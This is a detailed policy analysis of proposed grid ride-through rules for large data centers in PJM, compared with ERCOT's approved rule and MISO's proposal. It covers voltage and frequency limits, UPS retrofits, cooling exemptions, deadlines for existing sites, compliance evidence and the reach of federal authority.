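A future drafting team would still have to settle several questions that affect how strict the limits are in practice. It would have to decide where to measure voltage, because a dip can be deeper at a UPS than at the grid connection, and whether cooling equipment has to meet the same limits as the computers, since some of it has no battery backup. It would also have to decide how owners prove compliance and how a data center's obligations fit with those of a power plant that shares its grid connection. The request proposes different requirements and dates for sites that already operate or have signed connection agreements. The working group said it was testing its proposals against past events where possible, which would help show whether a curve would have kept the Virginia load connected.

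### The work plan due in March 2027

The second-phase work plan that FERC ordered in July is an informational filing, and FERC said it did not expect the plan to be "fully comprehensive". The order sets a deadline for the plan but not for a ride-through standard. FERC could impose a deadline for the standard later, as it did for the first phase.

The plan will probably include two other requests that the working group intended to finish by the end of 2026. One would require data centers to report unexpected responses to grid disturbances, find the root cause and develop a remedy. It would also include the model validation requirement that CLO-001 leaves out. The other would require planners and grid operators to study the loss and return of whole clusters of sites. The group referred a separate request on security to NERC's Security Working Group.

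NERC is also changing its procedures and plans to retire the Standards Committee, which authorized the first project in March. Meier warned that this makes the start of the two newer requests uncertain. The disturbance-performance request is further along, but it also needs authorization before drafting can begin.

The first phase took about eight months from authorization to filing, and Brinckman's forecast implies up to about four more for FERC's approval. If drafting of a ride-through standard in the second phase started in January 2027 and kept the same pace, NERC would file it in September 2027 and FERC might approve it in January 2028. With the shortest interval in the July implementation plan, the limits would take effect around October 2028, though disputes over what the limits should be could easily delay that. If computational load in PJM's region grows evenly toward the top of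 PJM's forecast, about 14 GW more will have connected there by October 2028.

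## What PJM proposes: staying connected through voltage and frequency disturbances

PJM would set numerical limits, which NERC left out of its first phase. A large data center would have to stay connected through voltage dips of a specified depth and length, keep drawing some power during most of them, and return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds. PJM published detailed limits in a draft dated September 1 and marked them as subject to revision, so the limits it filed on November 16 may differ.

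PJM's draft puts the definition of a Large Computational Load and the duty to comply in the tariff, and the numerical limits in Manual 14B, PJM's planning handbook. PJM does not normally need FERC's approval to revise a manual, so it could tighten the limits later without another filing. But FERC objected in June that the tariff itself specifies no ride-through requirements, and it may not be satisfied with a tariff that refers to a manual for them.

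The numbers are minimums. Each transmission owner would set its own requirements, which could be stricter, and would have to treat similar sites alike.

### The limits in the September draft

The voltage limits apply at the point where the site takes power from the grid, or at the plant's connection point for a co-located load.

| Voltage (p.u.) | Site must stay connected for | Power drawn from the grid in that time |
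|---|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | No minimum | No requirement |
| 1.10 to 1.20 | 1 second | Same as before |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | Indefinitely | Same as before |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2 seconds | May fall in proportion to voltage |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.5 seconds | May fall in proportion to voltage |
| Below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds | May fall as far as necessary |

The two-second recovery period starts when voltage returns to between 0.90 and 1.10 p.u. If voltage overshoots 1.10, as it might when many sites have cut their demand, the period starts only once voltage falls back into that range. Two seconds is the default, and PJM would allow longer where studies show that the grid needs a slower return.

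These limits differ most from the ITIC curve, on which many UPS settings are based, during deep voltage dips. Under the ITIC curve, computer equipment should keep working for 20 milliseconds at 0.6 p.u., while PJM would have the site stay connected for 500 milliseconds. At 0.85 p.u. PJM is more lenient, requiring 2 seconds where the ITIC curve requires 10. A UPS that protects its servers can still violate PJM's limits, because they apply to whether the site keeps drawing power from the grid.

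PJM described the September proposal as a requirement to stay connected during normally cleared disturbances. But the limits depend only on the depth and length of the voltage dip, so they would also cover a fault that backup protection clears in a fifth of a second. If a dip lasts longer than the limit for its depth, the site may disconnect, and the draft sets no time for it to reconnect.

PJM attributes the second wave of load loss in July 2026 to high voltage after the first sites disconnected. The draft's high-voltage limits would have allowed the second-wave sites to disconnect only if voltage had stayed above 1.10 p.u. for a full second or had exceeded 1.20 p.u. In the 2024 event, voltage peaked at 1.07 p.u.

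Two points in the draft need clarifying. It specifies root-mean-square voltage, a standard kind of average over the alternating current's cycle, but not which of the three phases to measure. Suppose one phase falls to 0.4 p.u. and the others stay at 1.0. Using the lowest phase would put the site in the bottom band, where it may stop drawing power, while using the average of 0.8 would require it to keep drawing at least 80%. The draft also does not specify how to count a dip that passes through several bands as voltage recovers.

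The frequency limits are simpler:

| Frequency (Hz) | Site must stay connected for |
|---|---|
| Above 61.8 | No minimum |
| 61.2 to 61.8 | 299 seconds |
| 58.8 to 61.2 | Indefinitely |
| 57.0 to 58.8 | 299 seconds |
| Below 57.0 | No minimum |

The 299 seconds are a total for any ten-minute period, so several shorter disturbances can use them up. In the two outer bands, a site "should" keep its consumption within 10% of the earlier level. The draft uses "shall" for staying connected, so the 10% figure looks like advice rather than a requirement. A site does not have to stay connected if it is taking part in underfrequency load shedding, in which utilities disconnect customers to stop a fall in frequency.

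None of the load transfers in Virginia brought the frequency close to these limits. It peaked at 60.092 Hz in July 2026, less than a tenth of the way from 60 Hz to the 61.2 Hz edge of the continuous band. The voltage limits matter far more for events like that one.

### A 300 MW site in a routine fault

Suppose a 300 MW data center is running at full load when lightning strikes a line, and voltage at the site falls to 0.7 p.u. for 100 milliseconds. The site has to stay connected for up to 500 milliseconds at that voltage, so it can't disconnect during this dip. Because voltage has fallen by 30%, the site may cut its draw by 30%, from 300 MW to 210 MW.

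Once voltage has recovered, the site has two seconds to reach 270 MW. If it dropped the full 90 MW allowed during the dip, it must regain at least 60 MW in that time. There is no deadline for the remaining 30 MW.

The batteries need very little energy for this. They supply 90 MW for a tenth of a second, then a steadily shrinking share for two seconds:

(90 × 0.1) + (½ × 90 × 2) = 99 megajoules, or about 28 kilowatt-hours.

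A battery that could run the whole site for one minute would hold 5,000 kilowatt-hours, so covering the dip would use about half a percent of its energy.

Kosterev's typical UPS settings would violate the draft's limits on how much load a site can shed and how quickly it must return. The UPS would stop drawing grid power altogether, although the draft lets it shed only 30%, and it would not return to 90% until about 13 to 24 seconds after voltage recovers. In a dip below 0.50 p.u., the draft allows a site to drop to zero, but the UPS would still take at least six times as long to return as the draft permits.

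### The 150% limit on current

The site in the example could also choose to keep drawing its full 300 MW during the dip. Its current would then rise to 143% of normal. PJM would cap current during a dip at 150% of the most the site draws in normal operation. A fully loaded site with constant power reaches that cap when

1 ÷ V = 1.5, so V = 0.667 p.u.

In any deeper dip, it must let its consumption fall. A rule requiring full power at every voltage would therefore contradict the cap across about two-thirds of the voltage range.

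PJM's draft avoids the contradiction with a range of permitted consumption. Between 0.50 and 0.90 p.u., the least a fully loaded site may draw is V times its earlier power, and the most is 1.5 × V times that power or the full amount, whichever is smaller. Below 0.50 p.u. the minimum disappears. For the 300 MW site, the range is:

| Voltage (p.u.) | Least it may draw | Most it may draw |
|---|---|---|
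| 0.85 | 255 MW | 300 MW |
| 0.70 | 210 MW | 300 MW |
| 0.60 | 180 MW | 270 MW |
| 0.55 | 165 MW | 248 MW |
| 0.40 | 0 | 180 MW |
| 0.25 | 0 | 113 MW |

Power is voltage times current, so a site that cuts its power in proportion to voltage is holding its current constant. A site can therefore meet the minimum without a larger rectifier, as long as the rectifier keeps drawing its normal current when voltage falls, instead of shutting down, and the battery makes up the difference. An electric heater's power falls with the square of voltage, so at 0.7 p.u. it draws only 49% of its normal power. A data center that held its current constant would draw 70%, making it a steadier load than the heater if it returned to normal power as promptly.

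The cap keeps sites from deepening the voltage dip and pushing nearby sites into a lower voltage band. It is based on the site's maximum current, not the current it was drawing before the fault, so a lightly loaded site has more room to increase its current. If the 300 MW site were drawing only 150 MW, it could keep drawing that power until voltage fell to 0.33 p.u.

The proposal also limits overcurrent to half a second, but a site must stay connected for up to two seconds when voltage is between 0.80 and 0.90 p.u. If voltage stays at 0.85 p.u. for the full two seconds, a fully loaded 300 MW site may draw between 255 and 300 MW for the first half second. After that, it must draw exactly 255 MW, because that is both the minimum allowed and the most it can draw at this voltage without exceeding its normal maximum current. No real site can hit a single value exactly, so the rule would need a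 small tolerance.

### Why the return takes two seconds

A recovery time limits how long the surplus of power lasts. Suppose all the load lost in July 2026, about 3.87 GW, had dropped to zero and then returned steadily over two seconds. With the earlier assumption about the energy in the Eastern Interconnection's rotating machines, frequency would begin to rise at 0.058 Hz per second. The total rise would be

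½ × 2 × 0.058 = 0.058 Hz,

before any help from generator controls. The measured rise in July was 0.092 Hz. The gain in frequency would thus be real but modest.

Voltage would benefit more. In July, if the load had come back in two seconds, Dominion would have needed little of the switching it did over nearly four minutes to lower the voltage, and the diesel generators would not have had time to start.

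If thousands of megawatts of load return at once, they draw heavy current through a network that has just lost a line, which could pull voltage down again. This is presumably why PJM would accept a slower recovery where studies support one.

### Cooling equipment and the missing tenth

PJM would allow cooling and other mechanical equipment to trip whenever voltage falls below 0.35 p.u., however briefly. The site could then subtract that equipment's consumption from the baseline used to set how much load it must restore. If 60 MW of the 300 MW site is cooling and all of it trips, the baseline becomes 240 MW and the site has to return to 90% of that, or 216 MW. The site could therefore comply while drawing 84 MW, or 28%, less than before. The draft does not specify when the cooling must come back on.

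Even if every site complied, the allowance could leave about 1,200 to 2,100 MW off the grid in northern Virginia, similar to the loss in 2024. This estimate assumes that the two clusters involved in July are at their combined maximum load of about 6,440 MW, that cooling makes up 10 to 25% of that load and all of it trips, and that only 90% of the remaining load returns. It is a worst case, because voltage would also have to fall below 0.35 p.u. at every site and every site would have to use its whole allowance. But in 2024, voltage in the area that lost load did fall to between 0.25 and 0.40 p.u.

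This exemption does not apply to shallower voltage dips. If the same 60 MW of cooling tripped at 0.7 p.u., the site could reach at most 240 MW without it, short of the required 270 MW, so at least half the cooling would have to restart within two seconds.

The exemption comes from Texas, where ERCOT added it while negotiating its own rule. In March 2026 the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told ERCOT that it did not support quick adoption and wanted a process with engineering support to work through the options first. ERCOT then proposed the exemption below 0.35 p.u., but urged developers to make cooling equipment ride through as much as it can. ERCOT also left open a later revision once it knows more about what the equipment can do.

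Even with the exemption, some companies in Texas want a later deadline for cooling load. They say suitable equipment is not yet commercially available or proven, according to ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2026). An ERCOT subcommittee tabled their request on August 6, five days after the rule took effect. If the companies are right about the equipment, PJM's draft has the same problem, since its cooling exemption is no wider.

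### Repeated dips

PJM's draft covers repeated voltage dips, which matters because NERC attributed most of the 2024 loss to UPS dip counters. If a site would have to ride through each dip individually, it may not disconnect solely because the dips have reached a set number. If its equipment cannot work without a counter, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds.

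The fallback matches the July 2024 and July 2026 events almost exactly, since each had six dips in just over 80 seconds. A counter set to three would violate the rule, and a site that could disconnect only at a seventh dip would have stayed connected both times. But the fallback leaves no margin. If a second line failed within the same minute and a half, the seventh dip could disconnect every site that relied on it.

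A site that followed the draft would still reduce its demand briefly after each dip. In the 2024 sequence, the first two dips were half a second apart, too close together for the site to recover between them, so the two-second recovery period would presumably restart. The other four were far enough apart for a full recovery each time. The site could be below 90% for about 11 seconds in total, rather than for hours as in the actual event.

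Two transmission owners in PJM already have rules on repeated voltage dips, which Egan and Choi summarized for PJM's members. Dominion requires large loads that draw power through electronics to ride through at least six automatic reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, because it makes three attempts from each end of a line. AEP requires sites to ride through at least two consecutive excursions outside 0.92 to 1.05 p.u. A data center that counts dips and disconnects at the third would comply with AEP's rule, so that rule would not have prevented the main loss in 2024. If FERC approves PJM's minimum, AEP will have to raise its own.

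Dominion's requirement evidently did not prevent the July event. The current edition of Dominion Energy Virginia's *Facility Interconnection Requirements* (2026) took effect on April 1, less than four months before the event, and conditions for new connections do not by themselves change settings at sites already running.

### How Texas and the Midwest differ

PJM took much of its draft from Texas, in places almost word for word. The Texas utility commission approved ERCOT's rule, NOGRR282, on July 9, and it took effect on August 1, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). The two share the 150% current cap, the two-second recovery, the six-dip fallback and every voltage band from 0.35 p.u. upward. The main differences are:

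| | PJM, September draft | ERCOT, approved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time connected below 0.35 p.u. | 0.25 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Full load transfer between 0.50 and 0.80 p.u. | Not allowed | Allowed if the site returns within 0.5 seconds |
| Voltage that stays above 1.08 p.u. | Site must stay, up to 1.10 | Site may leave after 5 seconds, until 2028 |
| Highest frequency to ride through | 61.8 Hz | 63.0 Hz |
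| Lowest frequency to ride through | 57.0 Hz | 57.5 Hz |

The first difference concerns faults very close to a site. ERCOT's 0.15 seconds (nine cycles) and PJM's 0.25 seconds (fifteen cycles) are both longer than the six cycles in which protection normally clears a fault. PJM's longer time would keep sites connected through some faults where the first breaker fails and backup protection has to act. PJM's draft gives no reason for the longer time. It may reflect slower backup protection somewhere in PJM's large territory, or PJM may have merged ERCOT's two lowest bands. *Integrating Large Loads Performance Requirements*, a presentation from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), recommends basing such curves on how long local, remote and delayed faults take to clear in each part of the network. Under that approach, it makes sense for the curves to vary somewhat between regions.

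The load-transfer option matters more to equipment makers. Some UPS units cannot split a load between the grid and the battery, so they must switch it entirely to one or the other. In Texas, such a unit can comply in a dip to 0.7 p.u. if it starts returning to the grid within a quarter of a second of voltage recovering and reaches 90% within half a second. Each device may do this once per disturbance. PJM's draft has no equivalent, so the same unit would not comply there, however quickly it returned. ERCOT also has a transition rule for sites that complete their connection agreements by January 1, 2028. If their equipment cannot reduce power in proportion to voltage, they may cut power as far as they need to and take the full two seconds to return.

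The half-second limit makes sense on a small grid. Under the earlier assumption for Texas, a sudden loss of 3.87 GW raises frequency at 0.58 Hz per second. If that load returned steadily over two seconds, the rise would be about 0.58 Hz, well beyond the 60.4 Hz that ERCOT tries not to exceed. If it stayed away for a quarter of a second and was fully back a quarter of a second later, the rise would be

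(0.25 + ½ × 0.25) × 0.58 = 0.22 Hz.

ERCOT does allow two seconds after dips below 0.50 p.u., but these deeper dips affect fewer sites. In the simple model from the first section, voltage falls below 0.50 only where the impedance to the fault is less than the impedance to the power sources, and below 0.80 wherever it is less than four times the impedance to the power sources. More load is likely to be inside that wider area, so a quick return matters more there.

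Grid size probably also explains the higher frequency limit in Texas. If data centers disconnected at high frequency, they would push the frequency higher still. A small grid reaches high frequencies sooner, so ERCOT has more reason to keep its data centers connected when frequency is high. At low frequency, a data center that disconnects helps raise the frequency, so a looser lower limit is less risky. ERCOT first proposed a lower limit of 57.0 Hz but agreed to 57.5 Hz when the Data Center Coalition pointed out that NERC's PRC-024-3 standard for generators uses that figure in Texas.

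PJM's draft exempts only sites in a load-shedding program. ERCOT's rule also exempts sites that sell ERCOT a service requiring them to cut demand when frequency changes.

MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, wants a faster recovery than either. Global Transmission's *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal to FERC* (2026) dates MISO's filing to August 28, and Utility Dive reported that MISO asked for an effective date of December 4. In the draft that Egan and Choi compared with PJM's, a site has one second to return to 90%, again unless studies support a slower recovery. As in PJM's proposal, a site may not reduce its load in the normal range, but may reduce it proportionally in the next range and as much as necessary beyond that. MISO's frequency limits match those in PRC-029-1, the ride-through standard for wind, solar and battery plants, and PJM has the same upper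 limit of 61.8 Hz.

MISO's shorter return time is harder to explain by physics, because MISO and PJM are both in the Eastern Interconnection. A one-second return would halve the frequency rise in the July example, to about 0.03 Hz, but frequency was not the main concern in the East. MISO may have chosen one second because it thinks modern equipment can do it. A single design for all three regions would have to meet PJM's quarter of a second at zero voltage, MISO's one-second return and ERCOT's 63 Hz.

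The rules also differ in what happens after a site fails to ride through a disturbance. In Texas the customer has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to submit a plan, and normally 180 more to carry it out. If ERCOT sees an imminent risk, it can order the site to disconnect until the customer shows that it can comply. PJM's draft has no such procedure for investigating a failure.

Neither PJM nor ERCOT sets a deadline for reconnecting sites that disconnect during a dip outside the limits. AEP, which also operates in Texas, asked for a two-second return in those cases too. ERCOT agreed that this would be desirable but declined to require it, because owners might respond by letting their sites trip in dips they could have ridden through. That worry is reasonable for a single site, but the rare faults that outlast the limits tend to be the most severe, and many data centers could then disconnect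 at once with no deadline to return.

### What PJM leaves for 2027

The largest omission is ramp rates, which FERC named alongside ride-through in its June order. Egan and Choi planned to set a ramp-rate limit in the first quarter of 2027. PJM would develop a broader "design envelope" for large computational loads in the second quarter, and its members would review and endorse it in the third. PJM also expects to refine the ride-through limits.

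A ramp-rate limit would address changes in demand not caused by faults, such as the start or end of a large AI training run. MISO included one in its August filing. According to Utility Dive, MISO argued that managing rapid changes in demand reduces mismatches between supply and demand and sudden shifts in power flows on its lines. PJM's voltage limits would not prevent these changes in demand because they apply only after a grid disturbance.

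PJM will have to make an exception in the new ramp limit for recovery after a fault, because the recovery requirement sets a minimum speed for a site's return and a ramp limit would set a maximum. After a dip below 0.50 p.u., a 300 MW site may have to go from zero to 270 MW in two seconds, a rate of 8,100 MW per minute. Under an ordinary ramp limit of, say, 30 MW per minute, the same return would take nine minutes, and the site could not meet both requirements. For a site that was allowed to disconnect because the dip was outside the limits, a slow and coordinated return would usually be safer, and a ramp limit could provide the control over it that the September draft lacks.

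## Data centers already built: deadlines, retrofits and exemptions

PJM would hold existing data centers to the same ride-through limits as new ones and would generally give them a year to comply. Texas exempts most sites that were operating or had firm contracts when ERCOT proposed its rule. The sites that disconnected from the grid in July 2026 are still in place, and their owners chose the equipment before PJM had ride-through limits. How soon PJM's rule could prevent a similar disconnection therefore depends mostly on how it treats existing sites.

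### PJM's deadlines

According to PJM, an existing site must comply within one year of the rule's effective date or of starting commercial operation, whichever is later. If FERC accepts the requested date of January 16, 2027, a data center running today would have until January 16, 2028.

The allowance also covers many sites that do not exist yet. PJM's September draft includes a site in the transition class if, before the cutoff, it has started a connection study with its transmission owner, signed a connection or service agreement, begun construction or entered commercial operation. For example, if a developer started a study in October 2026 and opened the site in June 2029, the site would have until June 2030 to comply. If the study started in February 2027 instead, the site would have to show compliance before it could connect.

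This could leave a lot of new load outside the rule for a time. If computational load grows toward the top of PJM's forecast, about 7 GW will connect each year. If all of those sites started their studies before the cutoff, about 7 GW of load would be in its first year of operation at any given time, and PJM's rule would not require it to ride through a fault. That upper bound is nearly twice the load lost in July, though Dominion's and AEP's own conditions would still apply to some of the sites.

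The draft is less clear about expansions. A site must comply as part of a modification if it grows past 50 MW or makes any other change that PJM and the transmission owner consider material. But the transition class includes sites "undergoing a Material Modification". Most likely, only expansions already under way at the cutoff get the extra year. After January 2028, the modification rule would matter mostly for sites that cross the 50 MW line, because larger sites would already have to comply.

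Under the draft, PJM could also order an existing site to comply within 90 days, or sooner if necessary, if the site contributes to voltage instability or collapse, cascading loss of load, or another violation of PJM's reliability criteria. The events of July 22 arguably meet that test, since PJM attributes the second wave of lost load to the high voltage that the first wave caused. If PJM issued such an order on the effective date, the sites involved would have until April 16, 2027, nine months before the general deadline. According to a footnote in the draft, PJM was looking for ways to allow extensions to both this deadline and the one-year deadline.

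When PJM announced the November filing, it confirmed the one-year terms but did not mention the modification trigger or the 90-day power. The omission is weak evidence that PJM dropped either one. The September draft put the 90-day power only in Manual 14B, so PJM could keep it without FERC's approval. But FERC generally expects terms that significantly affect service to be in the tariff, and an owner facing a 90-day order would have good reason to argue that the power belongs there.

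| | PJM, September draft | PJM, November announcement | ERCOT, approved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site already operating | One year | One year | Exempt if running or approved to start by November 14, 2025 |
| Site under contract but not running | One year after it starts operating | One year after it starts operating | Exempt if it met further conditions by that date |
| Site that expands | Comply as part of the change | Not mentioned | Loses its exemption if the change is large enough |
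| Site that endangers the grid | 90 days or less | Not mentioned | No accelerated deadline for exempt sites |

### What Texas exempts

The Texas rule, as ERCOT published it in July, exempts a computational load that was drawing power, or had ERCOT's written approval to start, on or before November 14, 2025. A load with a signed contract also qualifies if, by that date, the developer had told the transmission company to proceed with construction and provided the money or financial security for it. In most cases, ERCOT must also have approved the site's connection study by then.

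Sites that did not need that study can still qualify for an exemption if their utility vouches for them, ERCOT approves the exemption in writing, and they start drawing power by December 31, 2026. The amount of exempt load can therefore keep growing until then.

The exemption has no expiry date, but a site loses it by making a large enough modification after November 14, 2025. ERCOT explained in January that this condition was aimed at sites that add demand above a threshold. An owner who replaces servers or UPS units without adding demand apparently keeps the exemption.

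ERCOT's cutoff date, November 14, 2025, is the day it submitted its proposal, almost eight months before Texas regulators approved it. The Data Center Coalition first asked for a cutoff of January 1, 2027, and later for June 30, 2026. Vistra, a power producer, asked for July 10, 2026. ERCOT kept its original date, which gave developers no reason to rush into contracts while the proposal was pending. But sites contracted during those months came under the rule as soon as it took effect on August 1, even though their owners had designed some of them before the limits were final.

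PJM is stricter than Texas with old sites but more lenient with many of those still in development. A Virginia data center that opened in 2022 would have to comply by January 2028, while a similar one in Texas might never have to. For a site that signed its contract in early 2026 and opens in 2029, Texas requires compliance from the first day, and PJM would allow another year.

### Should old sites have to comply?

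The argument for exempting existing sites is that their owners broke no rule when they built them. The owners bought equipment to protect their servers, utilities often approved the connections, and a new limit could make some of that equipment unusable. ACC (2025), an advocacy group, similarly told FERC in the wider proceeding on large loads that new federal rules should not retroactively penalize a data center that had already negotiated its connection terms. Its comments were about existing agreements in general, not ride-through.

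An exemption for existing data centers also matters less where most of the load has yet to be built. ERCOT reported in April that it had received requests to study connecting more than 410,000 MW of large loads by 2030. Developers will build only part of that, but even a tenth would be several times the roughly 6,300 MW that ERCOT had already approved to draw power. In PJM, by contrast, the existing 10 GW would still be a quarter of the total in 2030, even if the other 30 GW were built.

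Even so, Texas takes a risk by exempting its older sites. If ERCOT approved most of those 6,300 MW before the cutoff, exempt sites alone might be able to exceed its limit for a sudden loss of load. Exempt load that is prone to trip also leaves less room under that limit for new sites that fail to perform as promised.

PJM has the better argument for northern Virginia, where sites already in operation have dropped at least 1,500 MW on three occasions. A rule for new sites alone would not change how those sites behave. Requiring owners to replace working equipment is less fair than requiring them to change a setting, so a sensible compromise would require the best performance that existing equipment can provide and allow more time for replacements. The September draft does not make that distinction, although the extensions PJM was considering could have the same effect.

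### What a retrofit involves

The cheapest changes are to UPS settings. An owner can lower the voltage at which the rectifier stops, if the hardware has current to spare, and shorten the wait before the unit returns to the grid. The shorter wait is essential for meeting PJM's limits, because a UPS with the settings Kosterev gives as typical returns far too slowly.

A faster return to grid power would also remove much of the reason for dip counters. Suppose a fully loaded site had switched entirely to battery at each of the six dips of July 2024. With the typical settings and no counter, its batteries would have supplied the equivalent of about 38 to 61 seconds of full load in total. That could use up most or all of the charge at the largest sites, where batteries may last only a minute or two, so an owner has good reason to start the generators after the third dip. If the site had returned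 steadily over two seconds each time, the batteries would have supplied the equivalent of only about six seconds of full load. It therefore makes sense to change the timer and the counter together.

Changing the timer carries risks. Manufacturers include a slow return partly so that a backup generator does not pick up the whole load at once. If a unit uses a single setting for grid and generator power, speeding it up could overload the generator. A unit that returns too quickly could also switch back and forth during a long disturbance. The Data Center Coalition warned ERCOT in August that deploying untested controls or protection settings on a tight schedule could damage equipment or cause a larger simultaneous loss of load.

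The time a retrofit takes also depends on the number of units. Suppose a site has 240 MW of computing load on 240 UPS units, each rated at 2 MW and running at half load. A crew that takes one unit out of service each working day, changes it, tests it and puts it back would need about 48 weeks, nearly all of the year in PJM's proposal. More crews could finish sooner, but more units would be out of service at once, leaving the servers with less backup.

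If changing the settings is not enough, new firmware might let a unit hold its current steady during a voltage dip and take the rest of its power from the battery. Some units cannot draw on the grid and the battery at the same time. PJM's September draft does not include the Texas option for such units, so the owner would have to replace the unit or install other equipment between it and the grid.

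PJM measures performance where the site meets the grid, which allows that last option. A large battery system there could absorb the power that the servers stop drawing. At a 300 MW site with the slower of Kosterev's typical settings, the battery would have to absorb up to 300 MW but store less than 1.5 MWh, because the UPS units would return to grid power within 25 seconds. Most of the cost would be in the power electronics. Equipment that supports voltage, such as a STATCOM, could instead make the dip shallower, though it can do little when the fault is very close.

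### Cooling may be the harder part

Cooling motors present a different problem because their variable-speed drives have no battery. According to the coalition's August comments, existing drives often tolerate only 150% of normal current, which they reach when voltage falls to 0.67 p.u. if they keep drawing full power. Many shut down automatically below about 0.7 p.u., and the owner cannot always change that threshold. A drive without such a threshold still draws more current as voltage falls, so the upstream breaker may trip instead.

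PJM's draft excuses cooling equipment only below 0.35 p.u., which leaves a wide range of voltages in which existing drives may fail to comply. How much this matters depends on the site. If all the cooling trips at 0.6 p.u. and the computers return fully, the share of cooling that must restart within two seconds is

(c − 0.1) ÷ c,

where c is cooling as a fraction of the site's load. At a site where cooling is 10% of the load, none of it has to restart in time. At 25%, three-fifths of it does.

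The computers would also have to compensate during the dip, because the draft requires the whole site to keep drawing at least its proportional share of power. If a quarter of the load were gone, the UPS units would need 133% of their normal current. A fully loaded rectifier with a limit of 125% could not supply that, but one at half load could.

SB Energy, a developer, made the tabled Texas request, which asked ERCOT for 365 more days for cooling load. ERCOT's *NOGRR289* (2026) lists the request as urgent. Google and the developer Skybox Datacenters supported the extension in joint comments to ERCOT on August 31. All of these companies would benefit from more time, but the request is still relevant to PJM's timetable. PJM would give existing sites one year for everything, including cooling, and those sites may have older drives than the ones that concern SB Energy.

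### Costs and lead times

There is little evidence on what compliance would cost. The coalition told ERCOT that compliance could require "substantial equipment replacement" and new tests of the whole facility, and could take "months or years", but it gave no price per megawatt and did not break down the time by type of equipment. PJM's announcement has no cost estimate either. The only firm figure from Texas is ERCOT's own staff cost for administering the rule, $600,000 to $750,000 a year.

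It is hard to judge whether a year is reasonable without better figures. A year is probably enough for most changes to settings, but may not be for owners who have to order new drives or UPS units, especially if the owners of much of PJM's 10 GW order at the same time. The coalition asked ERCOT to allow extra time for documented manufacturing delays, and PJM would have reason to allow it too.

### Proving compliance without a fault

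An owner cannot safely test a data center's response to a transmission fault by short-circuiting a line. PJM's draft requires new sites to "demonstrate compliance" before they connect and existing sites to "achieve compliance" by their deadline, but does not specify what evidence either must provide. The coalition raised the same problem in Texas, asking ERCOT to specify which manufacturer documents, engineering analyses, commissioning records or test results it would accept.

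Equipment tests and site simulations could together provide evidence that a data center meets the rule. A manufacturer can connect one UPS or motor drive to a programmable power source, reproduce the voltage dips specified in the rule and record the response. The owner then shows that the installed units have the same hardware, firmware and settings as the tested unit. Engineers use the results to model the whole site and simulate the dips at the grid connection. At a June workshop, ERCOT (2026) presented its ride-through rule alongside a separate proposal for model data and model review that would cover all large loads.

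Failures can occur where separate systems interact. A UPS may pass its test, but a relay elsewhere in the building may trip first, or the cooling may fail to restart. Tests during commissioning can catch some of these problems, but an operating site has less freedom to run them because customers are using the servers.

Real faults are the best check, and they happen often enough to be useful. But one good result is weak evidence, because the Dominion site responded very differently to two similar dips. Checking the two-second limit also requires fast recorders, since control-room data can show that a site had not returned after 20 seconds but may not distinguish a two-second return from a three-second one. Yet under NERC's July plan, some existing sites could wait until 2032 to install recorders, four years after PJM's deadline for them to comply.

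Texas relies partly on owners to fix a site after it fails to ride through a fault. The Texas rule does not immediately penalize the failure, Utility Dive reported, citing Kenteel Engineering. Investigation, planning and repairs take about 360 days if the owner uses all the time normally allowed, nearly as long as PJM's transition period. The site could trip again in the meantime, unless ERCOT orders it to disconnect.

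### What the industry asked for

The most detailed public argument over feasibility took place in Texas, where ERCOT's proposal drew more than 30 sets of comments and replies between December 2025 and July 2026. PJM moved much faster. The schedule that Egan and Choi showed its members had only an education session and one more review between the first review in September and the November filing. NERC's first phase raised fewer retrofit questions because it sets no ride-through limits and the main new hardware it would require is recorders.

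In Texas, operators mostly disputed the numbers and the dates. The coalition proposed that sites ride through voltage below 0.35 p.u. for only 20 milliseconds. Google (2026) supported this, writing that its computing equipment can typically handle a drop to about 0.35 p.u. for that long without switching to battery. It estimated that this covers more than 90% of faults, but it also says its equipment far outperforms most large loads. ERCOT settled on 150 milliseconds, and PJM's September draft has 250. Both allow a site to stop drawing power during so deep a dip as long as it comes back promptly, which makes the difference less important.

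ERCOT did not accept the coalition's proposal to extend the rule to all large loads. After reviewing events on its own grid and in the eastern United States and Ireland, it replied in March that traditional large loads mostly ride through the shallow dips that cause computational loads to trip or transfer. It later promised separate requirements for other industries. When its technical committee voted in April, only two members, an industrial gas company and a steelmaker, opposed the rule, and four abstained.

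Suppliers had their own interests. Tesla, which sells large batteries, asked for exceptions for certain frequency deviations. Cooper, another supplier, cites new Texas facilities that their owners designed with the limits in mind. Even a good record there would be little evidence of the cost of bringing an older site in Virginia up to the same standard.

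## Whether federal authority reaches a data center

Texas regulates both ERCOT's grid and retail electric service, so it could impose a ride-through rule without federal help, but NERC and PJM need FERC's approval. The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and leaves retail sales and local distribution to the states. A data center is usually a retail customer, because it buys electricity to use rather than to resell. A rule about how its batteries respond to a voltage dip is therefore close to the boundary between federal and state authority.

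NERC relies on section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which applies to anyone who uses the Bulk-Power System. PJM relies on the sections that govern transmission service, so its rule can apply to a data center only through whichever company takes that service.

### Section 215: users of the Bulk-Power System

Section 215 gives FERC jurisdiction over all users, owners and operators of the Bulk-Power System to approve and enforce Reliability Standards. That jurisdiction applies whether a user buys power at retail or wholesale. A data center that draws 200 MW from a 230-kV line is a user in the ordinary sense. If it disconnects suddenly, the grid's voltage and frequency change, so a rule about its behavior serves reliable operation, as the statute requires of a standard.

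NERC must also register the company, which requires changing NERC's rules. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* lists three appendices that NERC has to revise to add a category. On October 21, before its November petition on the standards, NERC asked FERC to approve the owner and operator categories, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. If FERC approved the standards but not the categories, the standards would bind planners and utilities but not data centers.

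The act does not define "user", and a loose reading would include every household. NERC avoids this problem with thresholds of 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts, which limit registration to customers large enough to disturb the high-voltage grid. The act also excludes local distribution facilities from the Bulk-Power System, which weakens NERC's claim of authority over a site that shares distribution lines with other customers.

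A later ride-through standard would face a harder objection, which the first phase hardly raises. Section 215 describes standards as covering the operation of bulk-power facilities and the design of additions to them, and a UPS inside a private building is neither. NERC could answer that these are only examples, and that a standard can set performance requirements at the grid connection and leave the choice of equipment to the owner.

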